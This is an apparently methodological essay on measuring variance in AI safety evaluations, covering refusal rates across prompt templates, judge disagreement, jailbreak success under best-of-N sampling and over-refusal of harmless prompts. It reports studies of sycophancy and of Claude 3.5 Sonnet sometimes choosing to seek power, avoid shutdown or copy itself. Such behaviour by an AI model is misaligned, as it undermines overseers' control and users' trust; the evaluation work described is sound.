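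The variances include more than the effect of wording. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, each draw also used a different 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 questions. Changing the questions would by itself produce a variance of about 0.0002, and the reported variance for four of the five models was between 0.0001 and 0.0003. Wording may therefore have had almost no effect on some of those four. To measure the variance between templates, a tester can send the same requests in every draw. If the temperature is above 0, the tester would also need to subtract the noise from repeated sampling.

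### Refusal and misbehavior

No published study seems to have tested PromptEval on refusal or other misbehavior. The experiments on ReliableEval and instance-level randomization also covered only questions with correct answers.

The closest work fits similar statistical models to grids of AI models by requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected one response at temperature 0 from each of up to 192 AI models on every item in eight safety benchmarks, and estimated each item's difficulty. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same family of models to make safety tests more efficient. These papers suggest that a request can have a stable difficulty across AI models, but they don't show that a template has a stable effect across requests, which PromptEval relies on.

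Kher and colleagues tested a way to measure refusals with fewer responses. Their algorithms use the results so far to select which of 100 harmful prompts to sample next, which avoids extra sampling of prompts whose refusal rate is already clear. The design uses no templates and no pooling. Because some prompts get many more samples than others, the plain average of the responses would be misleading. To estimate the overall rate, a tester would have to compute a rate for each prompt and average those.

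The missing test of PromptEval could be run cheaply on a small open model, since a full grid of 100 templates and 100 requests takes 10,000 responses. A tester could hide 95% of the cells, run PromptEval on the rest and compare its estimates with each template's rate in the full grid. The templates would have to include personas and cover stories, because changes in punctuation are unlikely to affect chemistry questions and explicit stories in opposite ways.

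## Counting every source of variance: generalizability theory

A tester who samples many requests and templates can still get a different rate if she switches to another judge, rewords the judge's instructions or changes the temperature. Generalizability theory treats these as sources of variance alongside the prompts. The tester varies several of them at once in a crossed experiment, measures how much each one changes the result, then spends her budget where it reduces the error most.

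The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book. A student's essay grade depends partly on the question, the grader and the day, and researchers use the theory to measure these influences separately instead of combining them into one reliability figure. For language models, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, lists prompt formatting, temperature, disagreement among annotators, the choice of test items and vague scoring rules as sources of variance.

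### The two studies

A generalizability study is an experiment that estimates the variance from each source and from the interactions between sources. A decision study is a calculation that uses those variances to predict the standard error of tests nobody has run yet.

Suppose the tester puts ten requests into five templates and samples each of the 50 prompts four times, with one judge and one temperature. She can estimate the variances by hand:

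1. Calculate the variance between the four responses to each prompt, and average it over the prompts. Say this gives 0.08 for repetition.
2. Predict each prompt's compliance rate from the averages for its request and its template, as if the two effects simply added up. Square the prediction errors, add them up and divide by 9 × 4. Say this gives 0.03. Sampling noise explains 0.08/4 = 0.02 of it, which leaves 0.01 for the interaction between requests and templates.
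3. Calculate the variance of the five template averages, say 0.013. Each average covers ten prompts, so 0.03/10 = 0.003 of this is left over from step 2, and templates account for 0.01.
4. Do the same for the ten request averages. If their variance is 0.066, subtracting 0.03/5 = 0.006 leaves 0.06 for requests.

The four variances add up to 0.16, as in the earlier examples. But half of the 0.02 that came from wording is now counted as an interaction between template and request, because some templates work better on some requests than on others. In practice, mixed-model software does the arithmetic.

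For the decision study, Solomon Messing of New York University gives a formula in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. With one judge and one temperature, it reduces to

Var(estimate) = σ²(requests)/N + σ²(templates)/V + σ²(interaction)/(NV) + σ²(repetition)/(NVR)

where N, V and R are the numbers of requests, templates and repetitions in the planned test. The full version has further terms for judges, temperatures and their interactions. The tester can now compare designs before paying for them:

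| Requests × templates × repetitions | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 5 × 4 | 200 | 0.093 |
| 10 × 5 × 8 | 400 | 0.092 |
| 10 × 10 × 4 | 400 | 0.085 |
| 20 × 5 × 4 | 400 | 0.073 |
| 40 × 5 × 1 | 200 | 0.063 |

Doubling the repetitions barely reduces the standard error here. Collecting one response per request from four times as many requests cuts it by a third, with the same total number of responses.

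### Three judges and 50,760 labels

Messing applied the theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which funded his salary. He sent 36 of its prompts to four AI models (Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) and dropped three refusals, which left 141 responses. Three judges labeled every response as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five versions of the judging instructions and three temperatures. About 94% of the 50,760 labels were "safe".

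The table gives the main sources of variance, both for a single label and for the average of all the labels. (The shares for responses and for instruction × judge in a single label are worked back from the published figures.)

| Source | Share of variance in one label | Divided by | Share of variance in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0.8% | 3 | 43.8% |
| Responses | about 18% | 141 | 20.8% |
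| Response × judge | about 44% | 423 | 16.7% |
| Instruction × judge | about 1% | 15 | 12.4% |
| Repeated judging | 21% | 50,760 | under 0.5% |

The judges differed little in overall strictness, with an implied standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between their safe rates. They disagreed much more about particular responses, but those disagreements average out over 141 responses, while the differences in strictness average out over only three judges. In a large enough test, the source of variance with the fewest levels dominates the error, even if it adds little to the variance of a single label.

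The standard error of the safe rate was 0.019. Across this experiment and another on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. The decision study compared 360 possible designs, starting from a typical one in which one judge labels each response once. Three judges with three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. Using all five versions and repeating every label eight times would cost 120 times as much as the typical design and cut the standard error by only another 5%. (Averaging over judges reduces the effect of their disagreements, but not of mistakes they all share, which need a separate correction.)

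The wording of the judges' instructions by itself contributed less than 0.5%. The temperatures and repetitions were also the judges'. The four AI models got each AILuminate prompt in one wording and answered it once, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have refused or complied more often if users had phrased the requests differently. Differences between requests, between AI models and between repeated answers all ended up in the variance between responses. To learn how the wording of requests affects the answers, a tester has to vary it, as in the example with ten requests and five templates.

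Even for judges, the 0.5% figure understates how much the wording matters. Most of its effect is in the instruction × judge row, because a rewording that made one judge stricter didn't do the same to the others. With a single judge, this effect can't average out. The published figures imply that rewording the instructions moves one judge's safe rate by about 2.5 points, a little more than the typical difference between judges.

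I trust the ranking of these sources more than their exact shares. Most responses were clearly safe, so the variance comes largely from the eight or nine (6%) that were borderline. The formula also divides the variance between responses by 141, as if they were independent, but the 141 responses answer only 36 prompts, and responses to the same prompt probably resemble each other.

### From 44% to 87%

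An earlier version of the paper emphasized single labels, where response × judge had the largest share of the variance, at 44%. When Messing refitted the data with a logistic model, that share rose to 87%. The judges' disagreement was the same in both analyses, but log-odds magnify differences near 0% and 100%. The step from 99% to 99.9% is 2.3 units, while the step from 50% to 50.9% is 0.04.

The logistic model also fixes the variance of repeated labels at 3.29. That was only 1.8% of the total, which implies a standard deviation of more than 12 log-odds units for response × judge. A shift of 12 units would take a rate from 50% to above 99.999%. Each judge therefore nearly always gave the same label to the same response, and the 87% for response × judge mostly reflects how far apart the log-odds scale places probabilities near 0% and 100%. For a decision study about an average rate, the tester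 needs variances on the probability scale.

### Do the intervals hold?

Messing simulated tests in which the judge, instructions and temperature all affected the score, and computed naive 95% intervals from a single combination of the three. The intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items but only 5% of the time with 2,000, because the larger sample shrank each interval around the average for its one combination. He had enlarged the effects of instructions and temperature to make each one visible, so the simulation shows how the problem arises but not how bad it usually is.

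A test on real data gave a milder result. He took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two AI responses, and had three judges score each match under five versions of the instructions. Naive intervals from one judge and one version of the instructions covered reasonably well with 100 matches, but their coverage fell to 78% with 2,000. Coverage of the corrected intervals stayed at or above 95%. When the judges scored responses on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging over judges and instructions raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

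Averaging also reduces the gain from cherry-picking. Before launching Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants of it on Chatbot Arena. With one judge and one version of the instructions, a developer who published only the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 56 Elo points. Averaging over all three judges and five versions of the instructions lowers that gain to 32.

In the Chatbot Arena test, the "true value" was the average over the same three judges and five versions. The corrected intervals are wider than necessary for that target but may be too narrow for new judges. Messing computes the variance between judges by dividing by the number of judges rather than by one less, so with three judges the estimate is a third too small on average. Correcting this in the AILuminate experiment would raise the standard error from 0.019 to about 0.021. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too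 low when the largest variance term is estimated from three judges.

### A budget test on MMLU

Planning a test this way should also make its estimates more accurate, which Messing checked on 200 MMLU questions. Here an answer key replaced the judge, so "wording" refers to the wording of the questions given to the tested AI models. Three models answered the questions in four wordings at three temperatures, eight times each. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in average accuracy, while all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

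He then compared three ways of spending a budget. The first was to send each question three times in a single wording. The second was to send each question once in a single wording, which worked well until the questions ran out. The third, based on the decision study, was also to send new questions first, but to move on to other wordings after using all 200. The first design's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the decision-study design. With larger budgets, the decision-study design had about half the error of the second design. Its intervals covered the true accuracy at least 97% of the time, compared with 91% and 93% for naive intervals at the two smallest budgets.

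The halved error depends on the tester running out of questions. The full MMLU has about 14,000, so a real tester could have added many more before needing a second wording. The advice is more useful for refusals, because good harmful requests are harder to find than new templates.

The 2.7% depends on excluding one wording. Messing wrote a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before reaching an answer. He excluded it because his method requires every wording to keep the same answer format. If he had kept it and scored the cut-off responses as wrong, the terms involving wording would have made up 70% of the variance.

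### How large a pilot?

Crossing every source of variance with every other quickly increases the number of measurements needed. The AILuminate experiment needed 360 labels per response. Messing therefore recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings, two judges and three repetitions, which requires at least 540 calls to a model.

The earlier version of the paper tests this idea on judges' ratings of political ideology in AI responses. A pilot of 4,050 calls cost $16, and the full experiment of 54,000 calls cost $75. Pilot data were enough to identify the largest source of variance for both single ratings and pairwise comparisons. The predicted variance for the full experiment was within 6% for pairs but 25.5% too low for single ratings. Since the pilot was a subset of the full data, a separate pilot might do worse.

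Three templates are very few for estimating how much templates differ. In simulations the average error was small, but a single pilot can be far off. With three templates, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between templates runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed value, compared with 0.6 to 2.9 times for five. If the three rates are far apart, a pilot of this size can show that the template matters a lot, but similar rates could be a coincidence and wouldn't show that it makes no difference.

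### The same prompts, two different answers

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Jennifer Haase and colleagues asked 12 AI models for things to do with a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 responses per prompt from each model. An automated system rated how original the ideas were, and the researchers counted the ideas to measure fluency.

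| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| AI model × prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repetition | 11% | 34% |

Both columns describe the same responses. Some of the prompts asked for originality, for example by telling the AI model to avoid generic ideas or to play a highly creative person, but none was designed to increase the number of ideas. A share of variance therefore applies only to the outcome it was estimated for, and a tester can't assume that a share estimated for the length of a refusal, for example, also holds for whether the model refuses.

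The 36% also depends on which prompts were used. Only four of the ten were small changes to the basic prompt, such as a paraphrase or added typos, so the figure reflects differences in prompting strategy much more than differences in wording. The published interval, 35.8% to 37.1%, comes from resampling responses within each pair of AI model and prompt, and would be far wider if it also accounted for the choice of prompts.

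The share of variance due to prompts also depends on what the total includes. When a researcher tests a single AI model, there is no variance between models, and the model × prompt interaction becomes part of the variance between prompts. For an average model in this experiment, prompts then account for about 82% of the variance in originality and 31% in fluency. The researcher would use these shares as the intraclass correlations in the design effect.

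Messing's ideology data has a similar example, in which only the scoring format changed. When judges rated responses one at a time, differences between responses made up 72% of the variance. When judges compared pairs of responses, that share fell to 13%, and the share from terms involving judges rose from about 15% to about 50%. He also simulated using variances estimated on a strong AI model to plan a test of a weaker, noisier one. The predicted variance was off by 55% to 59%, but the recommended change to the design was wrong only about one time in ten.

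### When repetition matters most

In all of these decision studies, repeated sampling hardly reduced the error. Wang reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from much more data, covering over 100,000 pairs of AI models. In most tests, the noise from repeated answers (prediction noise) was larger than the noise from the choice of questions (data noise), so he recommends averaging over repeated answers.

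The two results are compatible because Wang studies paired differences between models. Pairing cancels most of the data noise but none of the randomness in each model's answers. In the test with ten requests, five templates and four repetitions, repetition contributes 0.0004 of the total variance of 0.0086 for one model's compliance rate. If a second model has the same chance as the first of complying with each prompt, the difference between the two rates has a variance of 0.0008, all of it from repetition. Doubling the repetitions would then lower the standard error of the difference from 0.028 to 0.020.

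Real models are never that similar, but versions of one model come close. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The data noise in the difference was about a sixth of the prediction noise. With one answer per task, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, typical models need to be about 11 points apart for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing and averaging reduce that to 2 to 4 points.

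Wang counts prompt formatting as prediction noise, which works if the tester draws a new format for each answer. If she uses one template throughout, repeating the questions doesn't average out its effect, which cancels out of a comparison between two models only if it is the same for both. Messing found that the effect of the harness, the software that gives an agent its system prompt and tools, differed between models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test for AI agents. He analyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 AI models in six harnesses, treating each harness as a different wording of the prompt. A model's advantage typically shifted by about 3.5 points from one harness to another. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Once he allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for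 all 16 pairs.

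## How much refusal and misbehavior rates differ between prompts

Whether one prompt template is enough to test a model depends on how much refusal and misbehavior rates differ between prompts, and on what makes them differ. Two prompts may ask for different things, such as a phishing email and a forged doctor's note. They may be close paraphrases, such as "Write a phishing email" and "Please draft a phishing email". Or one of them may add a framing, meaning a role or a purpose, such as "I train bank staff to spot scams". A single figure for prompt sensitivity can mix all of these, although rates often differ many times more between framings than between paraphrases.

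### Framings that add a role or purpose

The clearest evidence on how framing affects refusal rates comes from *DeflectBench*. Art Kanke asked four models to answer a claim with a fallacy instead of an argument. He put 80 claims into 15 templates and sampled every prompt five times, for about 24,000 responses. Some templates make the request directly. Others add that the user is running a political campaign or wants to manipulate an opponent, or give the model the role of a debate coach who helps students recognize manipulation. The table gives refusal rates for the two models that refused often.

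| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate coach | 0.6% | 0% |
| Direct request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused at most about 1% of the time in every framing. Refusal rates can therefore vary greatly across a set of prompts for one model and hardly at all across the same prompts for another.

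The choice of claim mattered far less. Averaged over models and templates, refusal rates for the 80 claims ranged from 19% to 30%, a spread of 11 percentage points. Two of the four models hardly ever refused, so the spread for Claude and GPT-5.5 alone would be about 22 points, which is still small compared with a swing of nearly 100 points.

It would be a mistake to conclude that refusals don't depend on what the user asks for. "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" and "The Earth is flat" are both harmless claims, and the task of dodging them is the same. Asking for a different fallacy does change the request, as with Claude's refusals of direct requests for personal attacks but not for red herrings. (Requests for a personal attack also name a target, which may explain part of that gap.)

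Twelve of the templates combine each of four framings with each of three fallacies, so we can compare their effects. For GPT-5.5, the framing accounts for about 82% of the variance between these templates' refusal rates, the fallacy for 4%, and their interaction for the rest.

### An intraclass correlation of 0.93

Kanke doesn't give an intraclass correlation, but we can calculate one from the published number of refusals per prompt. For GPT-5.5's 1,200 prompts, the counts were:

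| Refusals out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 44.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 48.4% |

1. The overall refusal rate is 52.8%, so the total variance of a single response is 0.528 × 0.472 = 0.249.
2. A prompt with one or four refusals has an estimated sample-level variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 5/4 = 0.2. With two or three refusals the estimate is 0.3, and with none or five it is zero.
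3. Averaging over all prompts gives 0.056 × 0.2 + 0.019 × 0.3 = 0.017.
4. The prompt-level variance is what remains, 0.249 − 0.017 = 0.232.
5. The intraclass correlation is 0.232/0.249, or 0.93.

At that value, five responses to one prompt are worth about 1.06 independent responses.

Differences between the 15 templates account for 92% of the total variance in GPT-5.5's refusals. Differences between claims within a template account for about 1%, and differences between repeated runs of the same prompt account for the other 7%. For Claude, differences between templates account for about 69%.

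*DeflectBench* reports a 95% interval of 52.3% to 53.3% for GPT-5.5's refusal rate, computed by resampling claims. That interval is right for these 15 templates. If the templates were treated as a sample from a larger population of framings, the standard error clustered by template would be about 13 percentage points, and the interval would run from about 25% to 80%. Even this wider interval treats the templates as 15 independent draws, although many of them share a framing.

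### Most prompts are near 0% or 100%

GPT-5.5 gave the same kind of response all five times to 92.5% of the prompts. If every prompt had had a refusal rate of 52.8%, only about 6% of prompts would have received five responses of the same kind. The behavior probabilities p_i therefore follow a U-shaped distribution.

A beta distribution describes the variation in refusal rates between prompts well. The beta distribution with the same mean and intraclass correlation as the data is about Beta(0.039, 0.034). It predicts no refusals for 44% of prompts and five refusals for 49%. The actual shares were 44% and 48%.

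In Larsen's results, 18% to 28% of the prompts flipped, meaning they got different labels across 20 tries. This can still fit a U-shaped distribution, because prompts near the ends of the U can flip too. A prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time has a 64% chance of producing at least one other response in 20 tries. The tries also covered four temperatures, and the labels included partial answers. When Larsen merged partial answers with compliance, the average share of prompts that flipped fell from 25% to 18%. Merging them with refusals lowered it to 11%.

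The prompts in the middle of the U were mostly borderline requests. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. The share was 22% for hacking and zero for self-harm, though there were only 15 self-harm requests. Random word choices rarely change a model's response when it has a strong tendency to refuse or comply, but they can when the tendency is weak.

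The published figures also allow a rough lower bound on the intraclass correlation. At each temperature, Larsen gives the average share of a prompt's five labels that match its most common label. For Llama 3.1 8B, this averages 95.5% over the four temperatures, so 4.5% of labels are in the minority. With five labels, the estimated sample-level variance is never larger than the minority share, so here it is at most 0.045. The model refused 79.3% of the time, which makes the total variance 0.164. The intraclass correlation is then at least about 0.73. The same calculation gives at least 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.29 for Qwen 3 8B. (The bound is loose for Qwen 3 because it refused 92.5% of the time, which leaves little total variance.)

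Each of these requests appeared in only one wording, so the correlations reflect differences between requests. In *DeflectBench*, almost all of the differences came from templates. Both distributions are U-shaped, as we should expect if prompts vary widely on the log-odds scale, where values far from zero correspond to rates close to 0% or 100%. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the distribution of rates has two peaks when the standard deviation exceeds 1.4.

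### Close paraphrases

Neither of these tests shows how much a rate changes when a tester rewords a request without adding a role or purpose. The most useful evidence on this comes from *Talked Out of the Truth*, which measures all three kinds of difference in one experiment. The researchers showed five models questions about images, told them a wrong answer, and counted how often they adopted it. They applied five kinds of pressure, such as a bare statement of the wrong answer or a claim to be an expert, and worded each kind in four ways. A mixed model then gave these standard deviations:

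| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Question | 2.26 |
| AI model | 1.43 |
| Kind of pressure | 0.94 |
| Wording of the same kind of pressure | 0.45 |

An increase of 0.45 in the log-odds raises a rate from 50% to 61%, or from 5% to 7.6%. That is modest but can matter. The models gave in 47% of the time when the wrong answer followed "It's", and 68% of the time when the same answer followed "The correct answer is".

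Within each kind of pressure, the rates for the four wordings typically had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, after allowing for sampling noise. That is a variance of about 0.004, or 2% of the variance of a single response. A tester who used only one wording would have a standard error of at least 6 points for that kind of pressure, however many questions she asked. The running example assumed a variance of 0.02 between templates, about five times larger. That would be too high for close paraphrases like these and far too low for GPT-5.5 in *DeflectBench*.

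These small differences changed one conclusion. In the original wording, the models gave in less often to users who were "absolutely convinced" of the wrong answer than to users who merely believed it (26% against 33%). In each of the three new wordings, they gave in more often to the convinced users. With all four wordings included, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effects of the two kinds of pressure. They still found that a bare statement works best, since the bare statement had the highest rate in three of the four wordings and the highest average.

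The 0.45 figure covers only a wording's average effect across questions, not how that effect differs from one question to another. The researchers ran each combination of model, question and wording once, so they couldn't separate these differences from sampling noise. The total variance between paraphrases of one request could therefore be well above 2%.

Evidence on refusals is weaker. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) used 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky, with five paraphrases of each. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7%, but their "confusion rates" were 41% and 0.4%, respectively.

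To calculate a confusion rate, Anonto and colleagues found the five accepted prompts most similar to each refused prompt. They scored each pair by how much the model's internal word representations, next-word probabilities and average uncertainty differed, then counted the refused prompts with an average score above 0.75. The similar prompts could come from other requests, and the score partly reflects how a particular model represents text. The confusion rate is therefore not the share of requests whose paraphrases got different treatment, and a rate of 41% doesn't mean that wording caused 41% of the refusals. To measure the variance between paraphrases, they would need to count how many versions of each request the model refused, which their data should allow.

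Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied how often 16 open models refused harmless classification tasks, varying the task, the persona the model was told to adopt, and the wording and answer format of the instructions. Wording and persona mattered less in more capable models, while the task and the choice of model mattered more. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, but only 1.4% of requests to do a logic task. Personas could still have a large effect, as with Qwen 1.5 32B, which never refused the offensiveness task without a persona but refused it 17% of the time with one.

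This supports the view that wording is becoming less important, but part of the trend has a simpler explanation. The variance between prompts can't exceed μ(1−μ), where μ is the refusal rate, and μ was close to zero for many of the newer models. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, but Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1%, so its variance between prompts had to be close to zero. A model that refuses harmless tasks 0.1% of the time could still be sensitive to wording on requests that it refuses half the time. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also used temperature 0 and identified refusals by searching for standard phrases, which can miss some refusals.

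A small test in mid-2026 gave 14 models 26 variations of prompts about honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, and the results were noisy. Nearly all the models' sycophancy scores changed more when testers reworded the prompt than when they repeated the original, but rarely in a consistent direction. The main exception was a hypothetical framing, which consistently increased sycophancy. Larger changes to the prompt didn't have clearly larger effects, and more capable models weren't clearly more stable.

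This is some evidence that wording matters in current models, but little evidence of how much. The testers used two or three base prompts per behavior and took four samples of each variation. With two base prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 18 points from sampling alone. An effect as small as that of a typical rewording in *Talked Out of the Truth* would usually be indistinguishable from sampling error.

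### Rare behavior

When a behavior is rare on average, the variance between prompts shows whether it has a small chance of occurring on every prompt or a high chance on a few. The populations below all have an average behavior rate of 1%, and the intraclass correlation determines the shape of each beta distribution.

| Distribution of p_i | Intraclass correlation | Prompts with a rate above 50% |
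|---|---|---|
| 1% for every prompt | 0 | None |
| Beta(0.09, 8.91) | 0.1 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | About 1 in 140 |

In the last population, 93% of prompts have a rate below 0.1%. The expected number of bad responses is the same in all three populations, but in the last one, anyone who writes or copies one of the worst prompts will see the behavior most of the time.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted beta distributions to the rates at which models complied with 159 harmful requests. They estimated the distributions' parameters, a and b, by maximum likelihood under a beta-binomial model. Typical values were below 1 for a and below 2 for b, which means that many requests have a compliance rate near zero while a few have much higher rates.

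The fitted curve also shows how quickly rare behavior appears when people try repeatedly. For large N, the share of requests for which at least one of N responses shows the behavior is about

1 − [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, the average rate is 9%, and after 100 tries about 73% of requests have produced the behavior at least once. If every request had a rate of 9%, practically all of them would have.

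Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. They combined the fitted value of a with the share observed after 100 attempts, and their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Predictions based directly on each request's observed rate were off by 12 points, mainly because they assign a success rate of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts. Attempts at the same request could also vary its wording, so the fitted distribution describes differences between requests rather than between exact prompts.

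A distribution that fits most prompts can still be badly wrong about the worst ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore fitted only the upper end. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the behavior probability p for each of, say, 1,000 prompts, either by sampling many responses or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model.
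2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each p to −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most extreme prompt in 100 typically has a rate of 0.1%, and the most extreme in 1,000 a rate of 1%. Then −log p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Reducing it by a third twice more gives rates of about 5% for the most extreme prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the most extreme in 100,000.

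Researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which the misaligned answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They tested samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts in which the misaligned answer never had a probability above 50%, and used the results to predict how many of the remaining prompts would raise it above 50%. These predictions were off by a factor of about 11 on average. Predictions from a log-normal distribution fitted to all the tested prompts were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

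An error of a factor of 11 is still large, and the method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models, and its answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it would do as an agent. The comparison with the log-normal is more informative than the forecasts. Most of the prompts provided very little information about the few that made the model misbehave, so a tester who fits a beta distribution to 50 ordinary prompts shouldn't rely on it to predict the worst prompt in a million.

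In other experiments, Jones and colleagues found the opposite case, in which no single prompt was likely to produce the behavior, but the behavior was likely to occur at least once across many thousands of prompts. An average rate across prompts can't distinguish the two cases.

### Measuring paraphrase variance in current models

Changing a prompt's framing can clearly shift refusal rates enough to make general claims based on a single prompt misleading. The best estimate of variation between close paraphrases is a standard deviation of about 6 points, measured for sycophancy on image questions. There seems to be no comparable estimate for refusals in the strongest current models.

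A tester could get one with a fairly small experiment. She would write 30 templates that differ only in phrasing, with no role, purpose or change of answer format, and put the same 100 requests into each. Sampling each prompt twice would give 6,000 responses per model, about as many as in *DeflectBench*. The second sample would let her measure interactions between templates and requests, which the sycophancy experiment couldn't do. With 30 templates, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between them would run from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the observed value.

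The choice of requests matters as much as the number of templates. If the model always refuses or always answers the requests, paraphrasing them will appear to make no difference. A study should include many borderline requests and report the variance separately for these and for clear-cut ones. Adding a few framings to the same requests would show the effects of paraphrasing and framing on one scale.

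The result would show how much error a tester risks by using a single wording. In the running example, 200 requests in one template give a standard error of 2.6 points for that template's rate. If paraphrases typically shift the rate by 2 points, the standard error for the average rate over paraphrases is 3.3 points, and one wording is good enough for most purposes. If they shift it by 6 points, as in the sycophancy experiment, the standard error is 6.5 points, and most of it comes from the choice of wording.

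## How studies generate paraphrases, and what those paraphrases represent

When testers need, say, 30 templates that differ only in phrasing, most now ask a language model to write them. If they treat these wordings as a random sample, the sample represents what that model would write if given the same instruction again. Testers usually want to know about a different population, such as the ways customers would phrase the same request.

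### From seed prompt to frozen set

Most studies write a seed prompt, generate variants of it, and check that the variants keep its meaning. They then remove near-duplicates, have people review some or all of the rest, and freeze the set before testing.

The seed prompt determines what every variant should ask for, so a vague seed causes problems later. To test refusals, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected ten harmful requests in each of 44 categories for *SORRY-Bench*. Their guidelines called for specific requests with a clearly unsafe intention, all phrased as commands. They excluded questions such as why the human race shouldn't be eliminated, because a model can answer those safely. Seeds can also be machine-generated. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) wrote 40 seeds by hand using a four-part template, generated 50 more with the same template, and then added 180 synthetic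 paraphrases.

Some researchers write the variants by hand too, as in *ProSA*, which used 12 prompts per dataset, three in each of four styles. When a language model writes the variants, they depend on its instructions. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) has a model rephrase harmless requests, keeping the intent the same and the length within a factor of two, and forbids it to add urgency or secrecy. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) instead translates harmful requests into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back again, because translation software doesn't refuse to process them.

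The simplest check on meaning is a similarity score. The back-translation study accepts a variant if its character-sequence similarity to the source is between 0.30 and 0.88. Above that range the text has barely changed, and below it the meaning may have drifted. But character similarity is a poor guide to meaning, because two prompts can differ by one word and have very different intents, as with "Explain how to spot a phishing email" and "Explain how to write a phishing email". The study therefore also has a language model compare each variant's intent with that of its seed.

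*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) removes near-duplicate prompts before generating four paraphrases of each ambiguous request. It compares prompts that share a type of harm and a type of task, and drops any that score above 0.7 on Rouge-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. The filter therefore makes the requests more varied, but not their paraphrases.

People can then review every variant or only a sample. Another benchmark called *RefusalBench*, from 2025, tests whether models decline questions that their source documents can't support. Reviewers checked 180 cases from each of its two versions, and the pass rates were 93.1% and 88.3%. The 95% interval around the lower rate runs from about 84% to 93%, so as many as one case in six in that version could be faulty.

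Freezing the set means writing all the variants once and sending the same text to every model, as the back-translation study does. Otherwise the tester can't subtract one model's results from another's prompt by prompt, and she may be tempted to replace wordings that give awkward results.

### Format changes and instruction paraphrases

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest population of prompt variants. It defines a grammar of prompt formats that varies the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the mark that follows them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. The words stay the same, so the meaning should too. Because the grammar specifies every allowed format, a tester can draw formats at random and know exactly what population they represent.

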